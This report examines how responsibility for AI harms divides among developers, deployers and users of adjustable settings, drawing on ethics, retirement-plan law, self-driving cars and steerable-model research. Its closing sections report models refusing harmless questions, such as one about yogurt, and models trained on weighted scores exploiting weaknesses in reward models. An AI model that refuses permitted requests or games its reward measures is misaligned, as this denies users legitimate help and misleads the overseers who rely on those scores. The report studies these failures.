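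They trace much of what they heard to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the effects of the whole system as somebody else's job. One participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a customer used the equipment to make gun barrels, he didn't see how he could have prevented the harm.

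Another had built a demonstration of machine translation from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because other people had written it. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with bias in the translations, since any engineer who built on his work would know about the problem. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus write that such remarks felt like statements of fact rather than excuses.

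The way companies organised the work reinforced the habit. One engineer said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so it wasn't part of his job. A technical lead at a virtual reality company was glad to have programme managers between him and the users. Another participant knew his current clients well but expected to lose track of how they used his product if he had 10,000 of them.

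Some participants had more influence than this suggests. One team that supplied face-detection tools removed the parts that would have made it easy to identify the people detected. Customers could still train their own models to do that, but it took more work. A developer of a trade-off setting has at least as much influence, since it decides the range users can choose from.

Widder and Nafus asked about software components, and their sample, built partly from contacts and referrals, can't show how common these attitudes are. Still, the interviews show how a developer could say that the father chose the setting and sincerely believe that this settled the matter. A slider adds one more person to the end of the chain. He also knows less than anyone before him, perhaps because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential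 or may not know that they have created one. Some risks also appear only when different suppliers' components interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

### The charge against AI companies

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, accuse AI companies of shifting responsibility onto their users. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a US Senate hearing that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom in how they used AI and to trust them to use it responsibly. Maitra and colleagues expect that when something goes wrong under this arrangement, people will blame the user's conduct and overlook the system's inadequate safeguards.

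Maitra and colleagues make the same complaint about disclaimers. ChatGPT carries a short notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This leaves the checking to users, even though the system's confident tone encourages them to believe what they read. Maitra and colleagues also object to how Altman announced looser restrictions on ChatGPT, including erotica for verified adults. He presented the earlier limits as a precaution for people with mental health problems and a burden on everyone else. They think this shifted attention from the company that introduced the risk to the users vulnerable to it.

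They don't claim that users are blameless, and they think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information generated by AI. They worry that, because the public has limited attention, a debate about how individuals should behave crowds out one about what companies should do. Their evidence for this comes from research on climate change. Their article is an opinion piece about AI use in general and doesn't examine any case where a company answered a complaint by pointing to a user's setting, but it does show that critics already read a company's talk of user freedom as preparation for blaming users.

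### Delegating in the open

Companies, councils and parents delegate decisions without hiding anything. Rubel and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their story. The chair again wants to drop phlogiston studies and knows that any committee will probably agree with her, because so few of her colleagues support the subject. This time, she sets up a full committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. She may still have obscured her part in the outcome a little, but she hasn't laundered her agency, because she only has to explain why she set up the committee and can do so truthfully.

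One real example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after consulting a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons that supported it. It also barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing them to include warnings about the scores' limits. Judges could still consult the scores, but they had to give their own reasons for a sentence.

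A developer could treat a slider in the same way. It could tell parents that beyond a marked point the assistant may state a dose without asking a child's age, explain why it offers that setting, and accept that it will have to defend the decision if a child is harmed. The father would then be answerable for going past that point, and the developer for letting him. The developer might well be unable to justify its decision, since openness about a bad decision doesn't make it a good one, but nobody could accuse it of hiding that decision behind the father's.

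### A test for laundering

To avoid the charge, a developer must not hide any decision of its own that would change how a reasonable person divided the blame, though it doesn't have to publish everything about the system. The father's case depends on two such facts, that the assistant stops asking about age at a certain point and that the developer could have prevented this. An explanation obscures the developer's responsibility if someone who had heard nothing else wouldn't realise that the developer had made the harmful behaviour available.

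It also matters who the choices are hidden from. Google tells firms that build on Gemini, in its guide, that the adjustable filters are off by default in recent models, but a parent using one of those firms' apps may never see the guide. Google has been open with its customers, and the firm has to decide what to tell the parent. Users need to know about such settings before they choose, while an injured third party, or a court or regulator acting for her, needs to be able to find out afterwards.

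Whether the hiding must be intentional is harder to settle. Rubel and colleagues think their definition probably covers people who launder their agency by accident, though they leave open how much the lack of intent matters morally. Elish says that operators can become crumple zones by accident or by design, and the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed seemed sincere. People can evidently obscure responsibility without meaning to, so a test that required intent would miss many cases in which users are left with the blame.

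Intent still affects how harshly to judge the company, and it can change over time. Nobody at OpenAI planned the cut to ChatGPT's Extended reasoning, and the company recorded the error in its release notes, so anyone who had relied on the setting could find out what had happened. The medicines developer may also have believed at first that the father's choice explained everything. Once its engineers have found the point at which the assistant stops asking about age, the developer knows that his choice is only part of the explanation. If it still says only that he chose the setting, it is deliberately hiding its own part.

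## The case for dividing responsibility by what each party controls

The medicines developer is right that the father chose the setting, but wrong to assume that more blame for him means less for itself. Suppose a landlord ignores three letters about a faulty smoke alarm, and it stays silent when her tenant falls asleep with a pan on the stove. If the tenant turns out to have been drunk, he looks worse, but the landlord is no less to blame, because her blame depends on what she knew, what she could have done and what difference it would have made.

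If a fire does £40,000 of damage, a court may have to divide that sum between the tenant and the landlord, so every pound the tenant pays is a pound the landlord doesn't have to. Blame isn't a fixed sum, so blaming the tenant more doesn't require blaming the landlord less.

One party's conduct can still affect what another has to answer for. If the advice firm had promised to make the assistant ask every parent for the child's age, the developer could reasonably have relied on that promise and would deserve less blame. Without such a promise, the father can answer for moving the slider, given what he knew, the firm for offering parents the slider's whole range, and the developer for what the assistant does at each position.

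### Choosing how much risk to take

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán work out such a division for AI agents, systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. OpenAI, itself an AI developer, funded this analysis of developers' duties. Castro also co-wrote the paper on agency laundering.

The paper is about attitudes to risk. Nate and Kate both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one because she would rather be sure of dinner. They agree about the food and the odds, so an assistant given only that information couldn't book correctly for both of them.

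A developer could build an assistant that imitates each user's attitude to risk, build one that does so within limits, offer a menu of assistants with fixed attitudes, or give everyone the same assistant. Each option gives the developer more control than the one before, and therefore more responsibility.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reject the idea that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and is ready to step in, so the adult bears most of the responsibility. Like the child, current AI agents can't appreciate why an action is right or wrong, so the people who direct and supervise them are responsible for what the agents do.

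Nyholm also compares two crashes from 2016. He assumes that Tesla had told the person in its car to supervise it and be ready to take over, which could make that person accountable. He assumes that nobody had asked the person in Google's car to supervise it, or given them the means to. Google itself monitored and updated the car, so the company was at least partly responsible.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use a travel assistant to show what a developer owes people who choose from a menu. Users can pick a very cautious version, a less cautious one or one that is neutral about risk. The developer should test all three before release and publish how many flights each version's users miss, how long they wait in airports and how much they pay.

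Suppose a developer reports that the least cautious version of its assistant makes users miss 4% of their flights. A woman who takes 25 flights a year can expect to miss one, and if she picks this version to avoid long waits, she has little reason to complain when it happens. But if the true figure is 12%, because the developer tested the assistant only on quiet weekdays, she can expect to miss three. The developer is responsible for understating the risk, while she remains responsible for accepting the 4% risk she was told about.

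After a particularly bad outcome, the assistant could also tell her how likely that outcome had been and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that. Clatterbuck and colleagues think her reply would be better evidence of her attitude to risk than a rating of the outcome. She could also change her mind after seeing what her choice meant in practice.

After testing and publishing, a developer still has to decide which options to offer users. A few clients might want an investment assistant that put all their savings into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies, and Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to offer one. They think developers may have paternalistic reasons to limit users' choices, though they accept that this is controversial and offer no general rule for where the limit should be. They also consider a developer negligent if it never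 tests, like a driver who never has her brakes checked, and reckless if it finds a serious fault and does too little about it, like a driver who knows her brakes are bad.

Their model of a good menu is a table from the brokerage Charles Schwab that compares three hypothetical portfolios. An investment of $10,000 in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in the conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in the aggressive one. The largest loss in that period was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one. Even the aggressive portfolio was only 80% stocks, because the experts who drew up the menu had ruled out anything more extreme. A comparable table for the father would have shown, for each position of the slider, how often in a thousand test questions the assistant stated a dose without asking a child's age.

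The default is harder to settle. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when you decide for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, if the back seatbelts in your car are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to be late because you were fixing the belts.

Clatterbuck and colleagues have doubts about this principle, because under it exposing people to losses counts as a harm but depriving them of gains does not. In Schwab's comparison, a client whose adviser was too cautious would have ended up about half a million dollars worse off. A developer therefore has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A cautious default is easy to defend for the medicines assistant, since asking a child's age takes a few seconds and a wrong dose can put the child in hospital. Someone decades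 from retirement might have good reason to complain about a cautious default in financial advice.

### The comparison with retirement plans

Many Americans save for retirement through a 401(k), a workplace plan in which each employee chooses from a menu of investments. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend these plans as a model for reporting track records. Administrators must show returns over one, five and ten years alongside a market benchmark, in a form that lets employees compare the options. The law that governs these plans, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), also divides responsibility for what happens to the money.

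The people who run a plan are fiduciaries. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fiduciary requirements for disclosure in participant-directed individual account plans* puts it, they have to act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members. Section 404(c) of ERISA protects them from liability for losses that result from a member's control over her own account. The conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *ERISA section 404(c) plans* (2012), and the main ones are:

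- The member can choose from at least three diversified investments with materially different risks and returns.
- She has enough information to make an informed decision, or the opportunity to get it.
- She can change her instructions for those investments at least once every three months, and more often if their volatility calls for it.
- Her choice is independent, which it isn't if a fiduciary put improper pressure on her or concealed important facts that weren't public.

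Even then, fiduciaries escape liability only for losses that are the "direct and necessary result" of her choice. If she appoints an investment manager, his individual decisions don't count as such results. By the same reasoning, a user who picks a bold travel assistant hasn't chosen each thing it does. The protection also doesn't apply to an instruction that could lose her more than her account holds.

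Under the Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007), the law treats employees who never choose an investment as having exercised control over money that their retirement plan puts into a "qualified" default investment. This is a legal fiction, but it protects fiduciaries only if they follow the regulation on default investments. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a plan can get this protection without meeting most of the usual section 404(c) requirements. An AI developer that treated everyone on its default setting as having chosen it would be relying on the same fiction without having to meet any outside standard.

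In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the US Supreme Court considered whether employees' freedom to choose excuses bad options in a retirement plan. Employees said the university's plans charged excessive record-keeping fees, offered options likely to confuse investors, and sold some funds in a higher-fee version when an otherwise identical, cheaper one existed. A trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal because the plans also offered the kind of low-cost investments the employees wanted.

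The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning 8–0. Fiduciaries have to evaluate each investment on the menu themselves, keep monitoring it, and remove it within a reasonable time if it becomes imprudent. Good options elsewhere on the menu don't excuse a failure to do so. The court didn't decide whether Northwestern had broken this duty, and sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider the employees' claims.

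The table applies these rules to a trade-off setting.

| Decision | Rule for a retirement plan | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Fiduciaries must remove imprudent investments even if the menu also has good ones | The developer answers for every setting it offers, and a safe setting doesn't excuse a dangerous one |
| Default | An employee who gives no instructions counts as having chosen the default if the plan follows the regulation | The developer may treat an untouched default as the user's choice only if the default meets an outside standard |
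| User's setting | Fiduciaries aren't liable for the direct and necessary result of an independent choice | The user answers for the balance she chose, but not for facts the developer hid or for the system's faulty decisions |

On this comparison, the developer couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the father could have chosen "cautious". The father's choice wouldn't count as independent either if the developer had known the assistant would stop asking about age and kept this from him.

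The comparison fails as a legal argument because AI developers generally have no fiduciary duty to their users. They can put their own commercial interests first in ways that someone running a retirement plan can't. *Hughes* interprets a duty that Congress imposed on fiduciaries, so a user can't rely on it against a company that has no such duty. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead appeal to a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm, which is less demanding than a duty to act solely in users' interest.

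The roles don't match exactly either. A plan's fiduciaries usually choose among funds that other companies run, much as the advice firm chose among settings the developer built. The developer also decided which settings to offer, so it had more control than the fiduciaries do, even though it is held to a lower legal standard. Investments also have long track records measured in dollars, whereas a developer may replace a model before anyone has a year of results, and a parent's irritation and a child's overdose can't be measured in the same unit.

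Section 404(c) also doesn't require anyone to make sure that employees understand their choices. Employees need only have the information or be able to get it, and the fiduciaries don't have to advise them. This standard is lower than the informed consent that Millar would ask of a car's passenger. A developer could meet it and still leave many users with little idea of what they had chosen.

### People who never chose

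When an investment fails or a traveller misses a flight, the person who took the risk bears the loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a case where other people bear the risk too. A self-driving car's owner hates being late, so the car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to give him the best chance of arriving on time. This endangers everyone else on the road, including pedestrians, and he can't accept that risk for them as he can for himself.

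In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović applies Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. He argues that he can assume the man who delivers his pizza agrees to be used as a means of getting it, since the man earns his wages that way, but not that the man also agrees to be run over by Bracanović's car so that it avoids hitting the back of a truck.

Unlike the pedestrian, the daughter had someone with the authority to accept a risk for her, because parents can usually make medical decisions for their children, provided they act in the children's interests. But her father could use that authority properly only if he knew what the risk was.

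The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the government should set the ethics of self-driving cars. They thought that even drivers who wanted only to protect themselves would be better off if everyone had to use the same setting. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides summarising their paper, Pan (2022) gives their example of three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 if both cars protect their own occupants and 1 if both minimise deaths.

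The example extends to two drivers, Johanna and Karl, whose cars are about to crash. One car must choose which car's occupants will die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses. A third person is equally likely to be riding with either driver. The table shows the expected number of deaths in each driver's car.

| | Karl's car minimises deaths | Karl's car protects its occupants |
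|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises deaths** | Johanna's car 0.5, Karl's car 0.5 | Johanna's car 1.0, Karl's car 0.25 |
| **Johanna's car protects its occupants** | Johanna's car 0.25, Karl's car 1.0 | Johanna's car 0.75, Karl's car 0.75 |

If both cars minimise deaths, the driver without a passenger always dies. Each driver is alone half the time, which gives 0.5 expected deaths per car. If both cars protect their occupants, everyone in a car dies whenever the other car controls the outcome. This happens half the time, and a car holds 1.5 people on average, which gives 0.75.

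Johanna and Karl can each cut the expected deaths in their own car by 0.25 by switching to protecting its occupants, whatever the other does. If both switch, each car has 0.75 expected deaths, compared with 0.5 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Gogoll and Müller thought that drivers who started with a more generous setting would eventually abandon it when they saw selfish drivers taking advantage of them. In a passage that Bracanović quotes, they conclude that the state should bind manufacturers to a single standard, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

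Drivers may be less selfish than this assumes. Krügel surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany about how a car should manoeuvre in various traffic situations, and found that they would take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that the conflict may be weaker when the choice is between risks.

Contissa and colleagues also thought a mandatory setting might put people off self-driving cars. That could lead to more deaths, because people who kept driving themselves would have crashes that a self-driving car would have avoided. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper from the economic research network CESifo, uses game theory to analyse this problem.

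Bracanović objects to both arrangements and would have no ethics settings. He thinks a mandatory setting still sacrifices some people for others without their agreement, and that a majority vote for it wouldn't make this right. But a car with no ethics setting still has to decide how much room to leave a cyclist when there is a truck in the next lane. Krügel points out that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone explicitly programmed them to. Removing the setting would leave those decisions with the developer, which would still be responsible for them.

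The argument for a mandatory setting also applies better to Johanna and Karl than to pedestrians. Each driver gives up some protection in one crash and gains some in another. Someone who never travels by car has no setting to give up, so she makes no such exchange. Her claim to protection has to rest on her never having agreed to the risk, which would be a good reason to limit drivers' choices even if the limit made drivers slightly less safe.

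Users' choices can also affect other people when no accident happens. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. If many people's AI agents took bold risks in a market, people who preferred to be careful might have to take similar risks or lose out. No single user causes this, but the developer can see what happens when thousands of people choose the same setting.

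### When a deployer chooses for other people

A consumer who picks a setting usually bears some of the consequences, but a deployer may bear almost none. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two tuberculosis tests, which can stand for two settings of a diagnostic system. Test A misses 10% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Test B misses 1% and wrongly flags 10%. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them infected, A would miss 10 infected people and wrongly flag 9 healthy ones. B would miss 1 and wrongly flag 90.

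A clinic that chooses A or B is deciding which of its patients will bear the mistakes. The patients didn't make that choice and may not know there was one. The clinic can't say they accepted A's missed cases, the way the travel developer could say its customer had accepted a missed flight. It has to justify the choice by the interests of the patients and, since tuberculosis is infectious, of the people around them.

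Unlike the clinic, which exists to serve its patients, an employer that uses an AI system to screen job applicants may have interests that conflict with the applicants' interests. If it sets a high threshold, it interviews fewer unsuitable people but turns away more who could have done the job. The employer might call this setting cautious, but a rejected applicant would disagree. A rule that defaults should be cautious is therefore of little use unless it specifies whose losses count.

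A job applicant doesn't consent to a screening system's threshold by applying. She probably doesn't know what it is, and she can't change it. The employer should be able to tell her why it chose that threshold and what evidence it had that the system would judge people like her accurately. The developer should be able to explain the range of thresholds it offered and how well the score predicts job performance. If hundreds of employers license the same system and keep its default threshold, the developer has in effect set a hiring policy for all of them, and applying to another of them won't help her.

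### When everyone points to someone else

The danger of dividing responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user is that each can blame the other two. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. The developer could accept every argument in this section and still issue a statement saying that responsibility is shared and the father should reflect on his part.

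Clatterbuck and colleagues examine a case that shows how badly sharing responsibility can go. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian at night while a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it. According to early reports, she had been watching a video on her phone. Vasquez said she had only been listening to it, and that she was looking at her work phone because Uber had told her to monitor messages there. Uber said she was supposed to do that only when she wasn't driving.

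Vasquez also believed that an automatic braking system was switched on, but Uber had disabled it. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the braking system would probably have prevented the crash. Uber's software kept reclassifying what was ahead and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, while the board's chair criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

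Although responsibility was shared in this case, the driver, Vasquez, took nearly all the blame, as Elish's account of moral crumple zones would lead us to expect. Yet investigators could identify quite precisely what Uber had controlled. It had disabled the brakes, given one person two jobs and designed an alert that came too late to help. Vasquez may deserve blame for looking away, but that doesn't excuse any of Uber's decisions.

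The objection is therefore strongest against a vague claim that responsibility is shared. It is weaker if each party has to answer a separate question about something only it could have changed. The developer would have to explain why the assistant stopped asking about age, and the father would have to explain why he moved the slider that evening. Someone must also be able to ask those questions and act on the answers. Prosecutors did this with Vasquez, but nobody did it with Uber in a criminal court.

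Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers say in advance what they will and won't take responsibility for. They praise Google for promising to take on the legal risk of copyright claims against users of its Duet AI tool. A developer could also use such a statement to disclaim everything, so it is useful only if it matches what the developer controls. They also warn that developers may try to avoid liability by asking users to approve an AI agent's plans at the last second. Users have very little control if they don't have time to understand what they are approving.

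There will still be cases where every party makes a small, understandable mistake and the combined result is terrible. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame in proportion to the harm. That is less of a problem for a view that doesn't require the total blame to match the harm. But the daughter's hospital bill is a fixed amount, and knowing what each party controlled doesn't settle how much of it each should pay.

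## How much of the system's behaviour the setting determines

If each party answers for what it controls, somebody has to find out how much a user controls by moving a slider. An invented example keeps the arithmetic simple. A man describes a colleague's symptoms to an AI assistant and asks what illness she has. The assistant can name the likeliest illness, name it with a warning that this isn't a diagnosis, or refuse to guess. The developer scores each reply for helpfulness and caution. The man's slider sets w, the weight on caution, and helpfulness gets the remainder:

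total = (1 − w) × helpfulness + w × caution

| Reply | Helpfulness | Caution | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Answer with caveats | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The assistant gives the reply with the highest total. The man gets the full answer when w is below 0.43, the answer with caveats from 0.43 to 0.60, and a refusal above that. If nothing else changes, the slider determines which of three quite different replies he sees.

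Real models learn from such totals during training rather than adding them up for each reply, but they can behave in much the same way. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", then asked it which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. At an even split, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness (roughly what the example calls caution), it replied that it couldn't answer.

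### The units behind the slider

Suppose the man leaves the slider at 0.5 and the developer switches to a caution measure that ranks the replies in the same order but gives scores twice as large. Or suppose the developer doubles the helpfulness scores instead.

| Reply at w = 0.5 | Original scores | Caution doubled | Helpfulness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.10 |
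| Answer with caveats | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.60 |
| What the man gets | Caveats | Refusal | Full answer |

Doubling the caution scores has the same effect as moving the slider from 0.50 to 0.67 under the original scores, and doubling the helpfulness scores has the same effect as moving it to 0.33. The man hasn't moved the slider in either case, so a log that recorded only "0.5" would be consistent with all three replies.

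Developers face this problem because their measures often come from unrelated sources. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the helpfulness score came from a model trained on people's choices between answers, while the humour score came from a classifier that labels text as humorous or not. One point of helpfulness is therefore not necessarily equal to one point of humour. Lee and colleagues also discuss an earlier method that trains a model to prefer whichever of two answers has the higher weighted score. They point out that unless the developer puts the scores on a common scale, the measure that varies most will determine which answer wins.

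### What "caution" rewards

With the original scores back in place, suppose the man moves the slider to 0.9 because he would rather the assistant refused than guessed. He gets a refusal, which totals 0.91 against 0.61 for the answer with caveats. But suppose the developer's caution measure gives credit for disclaimers, so that the answer with caveats scores 0.95 for caution:

caveats: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.925

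refusal: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.910

Now he gets a guess with a warning, and he would have to move the slider past 0.92 to get a refusal. The slider still gives him more of what the developer measured as caution, but he meant something else by the word.

Lee and colleagues found that models trained on one popular set of conversations, with most of the weight on harmlessness, refused harmless questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised them. A user who asked for a very harmless assistant got one that was less useful and, by the second model's scores, no more harmless. The problem didn't arise with a different set of questions, most of which were harmful, so a developer that tested only on those would have missed it.

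Humour is just as hard to measure. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked several models for a story about nuclear physics. One model, trained with weighted scores and set to 70% humour, replied that it wasn't an expert and repeated that it wasn't sure it should tell one. Luo and colleagues think that models trained this way tend to exploit weaknesses in the reward models. Lee and colleagues, who used the same humour classifier, say that it favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, which may be why a nervous apology counted as funny. Luo and colleagues chose this example to show the advantages of their own method, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

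### A reply that no weight selects

The developer also decides which replies the slider can reach. Suppose the middle reply is vaguer than before, says only that several illnesses would fit, and scores 0.5 on both objectives. Its total is then 0.5 wherever the man puts the slider. The full answer and the refusal tie at w = 0.53, with totals of 0.58, and at every other setting one of them totals more than 0.58. The system therefore never gives the middle reply, and moving the slider switches it directly from the full answer to the refusal.

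A user could still reasonably want the vague reply. It is more cautious than the full answer and more helpful than the refusal, so it belongs on the Pareto front. But a weighted sum can select it only if it scores above the straight line between its two neighbours. At a helpfulness of 0.5, that would take a caution score of more than 0.64. He and colleagues describe this as a known limit of weighted sums, and Lee and colleagues accept that their method's mathematical guarantees cover only the part of the front that weighted sums can reach.

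A defender of weighted sums could reply that the man loses nothing on average, because an assistant that tossed a coin between the full answer and the refusal would average 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.60 for caution, beating the vague reply on both. That may satisfy a developer with millions of conversations to consider, but the man is asking one question, and he would get either a confident guess or nothing.

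He could get the vague reply he wants if the control let him ask for the most helpful reply with a caution score of at least 0.4. The full answer scores below 0.4, and the refusal is less helpful than the vague reply. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier method that works this way, with a prompt that states a target level for each objective. The developer removed this option by offering a slider for weights instead, perhaps without realising it.

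### An objective with no slider

The colleague hasn't agreed to have her health discussed. The answer with caveats names the same illness as the full answer, so its warning protects the man from overconfidence but doesn't protect her privacy. If the developer has no objective for third parties' privacy, only a refusal protects her, and the assistant refuses only if the man happens to want a lot of caution.

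Suppose the developer adds a privacy objective with a fixed weight of 0.3, which the man can neither see nor change. Both answers score 0 for privacy and the refusal scores 1, so the refusal gains 0.3 at every setting. At w = 0.5 it now totals 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the answer with caveats. The assistant gives the full answer when w is below 0.35 and refuses when w is above that. No setting now produces the answer with caveats, and the man cannot tell why from the labels "helpfulness" and "caution".

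The hidden objective may well be justified, because a user shouldn't get to decide how much a stranger's privacy is worth. But with that objective in place, the man's choice explains less of the assistant's behaviour.

Even when privacy is adjustable, somebody still has to measure it. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, trained models to rewrite online comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer, such as age and job. Another language model judged whether each rewrite still supported a given guess about the writer. On one model, moving the control from one end to the other changed the privacy score by about 0.12, where 1 would mean the judge never found support. Karouzos and Aletras warn that even a good score wouldn't establish that the writer was safe from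 such guesses.

### How closely real models follow the weights

Researchers usually test a steerable model by asking it the same questions at eleven settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other, and averaging the scores at each setting. They then check how much the averages change across the settings and whether they change in the right direction.

Karouzos and Aletras did this with four open models of between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one small add-on for each objective and mixes the add-ons in the proportions the user asks for. During training, the same proportions also determine how much each objective counts towards the reward. They compared LambdaMix with four other ways of training a single steerable model, and with merged and separately trained models. They also tested it with parts of the method switched off. The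 table shows how far average scores for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, moved across the control's full range.

| How they trained the model | Movement in helpfulness | Movement in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Weights written into the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 |
| Mixture varied, reward weights fixed | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights varied, mixture fixed | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Both fixed | 0.117 | 0.169 |

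A user would have had the same eleven positions to choose from in every version of the model, but those positions changed helpfulness about 17 times as much with the full method as when the reward weights stayed fixed in training. The people who trained the model had therefore determined whether the setting would have much effect.

The scores have no everyday meaning, so it is hard to say whether 1.931 is a lot. Another task is easier to interpret. Models had to solve school maths problems while following two instructions about format, length or wording. On the 27-billion-parameter model, shifting the weight from the instructions to the maths raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 95% and lowered the share of instructions followed from 98% to 75%. Each of the ten steps moved both results in the expected direction. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it inside the required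 tags, so part of the gain may reflect better formatting rather than better maths. Even so, someone using this control would have had a large and predictable effect on the results.

A wider range isn't always better for the user. On the same maths task, a rival method moved accuracy by 0.77, compared with 0.48 for LambdaMix, but the extra range came from settings with lower accuracy. A developer could advertise such a control as more flexible even though it mostly added less accurate settings.

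Raising the weight on a quality doesn't always raise its score. On Qwen3.5-9B under LambdaMix, helpfulness fell once when its weight went up, and harmlessness never did. When the weights were written into the prompt, helpfulness fell three times and harmlessness twice. Individual replies are less predictable than averages. In an example from Karouzos and Aletras, a reply to a question about manipulative marketing scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on that quality, 5.8 with an even split, and 7.8 with no weight on it. A user who gave harmlessness no weight would therefore have got a more harmless reply, by the developer's own measure, than one who asked for an even balance.

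He and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well the order of the results matched the order of the requested weights, with 1 meaning an exact match. Their method scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. It also worked well on weights that weren't used in training. Training a separate model for each weight also scored 1.00, though on only five settings, but they say their method is clearly better than the alternatives on this test. Merging separately trained models averaged 0.98, and a method that writes target scores into the prompt averaged 0.85.

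This success didn't fully carry over to another laboratory. Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with four single-model methods, including their own version of the method by He and colleagues. On Qwen3.5-9B, all four moved helpfulness by at most 0.300 and made at least five reversals. The two results are compatible because the models and the training differed, and because the rank test measures the balance between two scores and can miss a fall in one of them. But a developer can't assume that a control that worked on one model will work on another.

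### Settings that the training neglected

A steerable model has to be trained on some set of preference weights, and the choice affects which settings work. Lee and colleagues trained versions of an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, on different sets. Training mostly on fairly even splits worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it left the model with hardly any range of trade-offs, and training mostly on extreme weights restored that range. No single set worked well for both pairs.

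Their solution, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the trade-off weights on which the model currently performs worst. They compared it with four other methods by each method's weighted score at its worst setting. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 0.760 and the next best method scored 0.407. On humour and helpfulness, the scores were 1.084 and 0.665. On a third task, which balanced short, clear summaries against faithful ones, three of the four other methods scored higher than MAESTRO.

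On the first two pairs of objectives, a user of one of the other methods who chose a neglected setting would have got a noticeably worse model than someone at a different point on the same slider. That user would have been choosing how humorous or cautious the model should be, and the lower quality would have come from poor training they didn't ask for.

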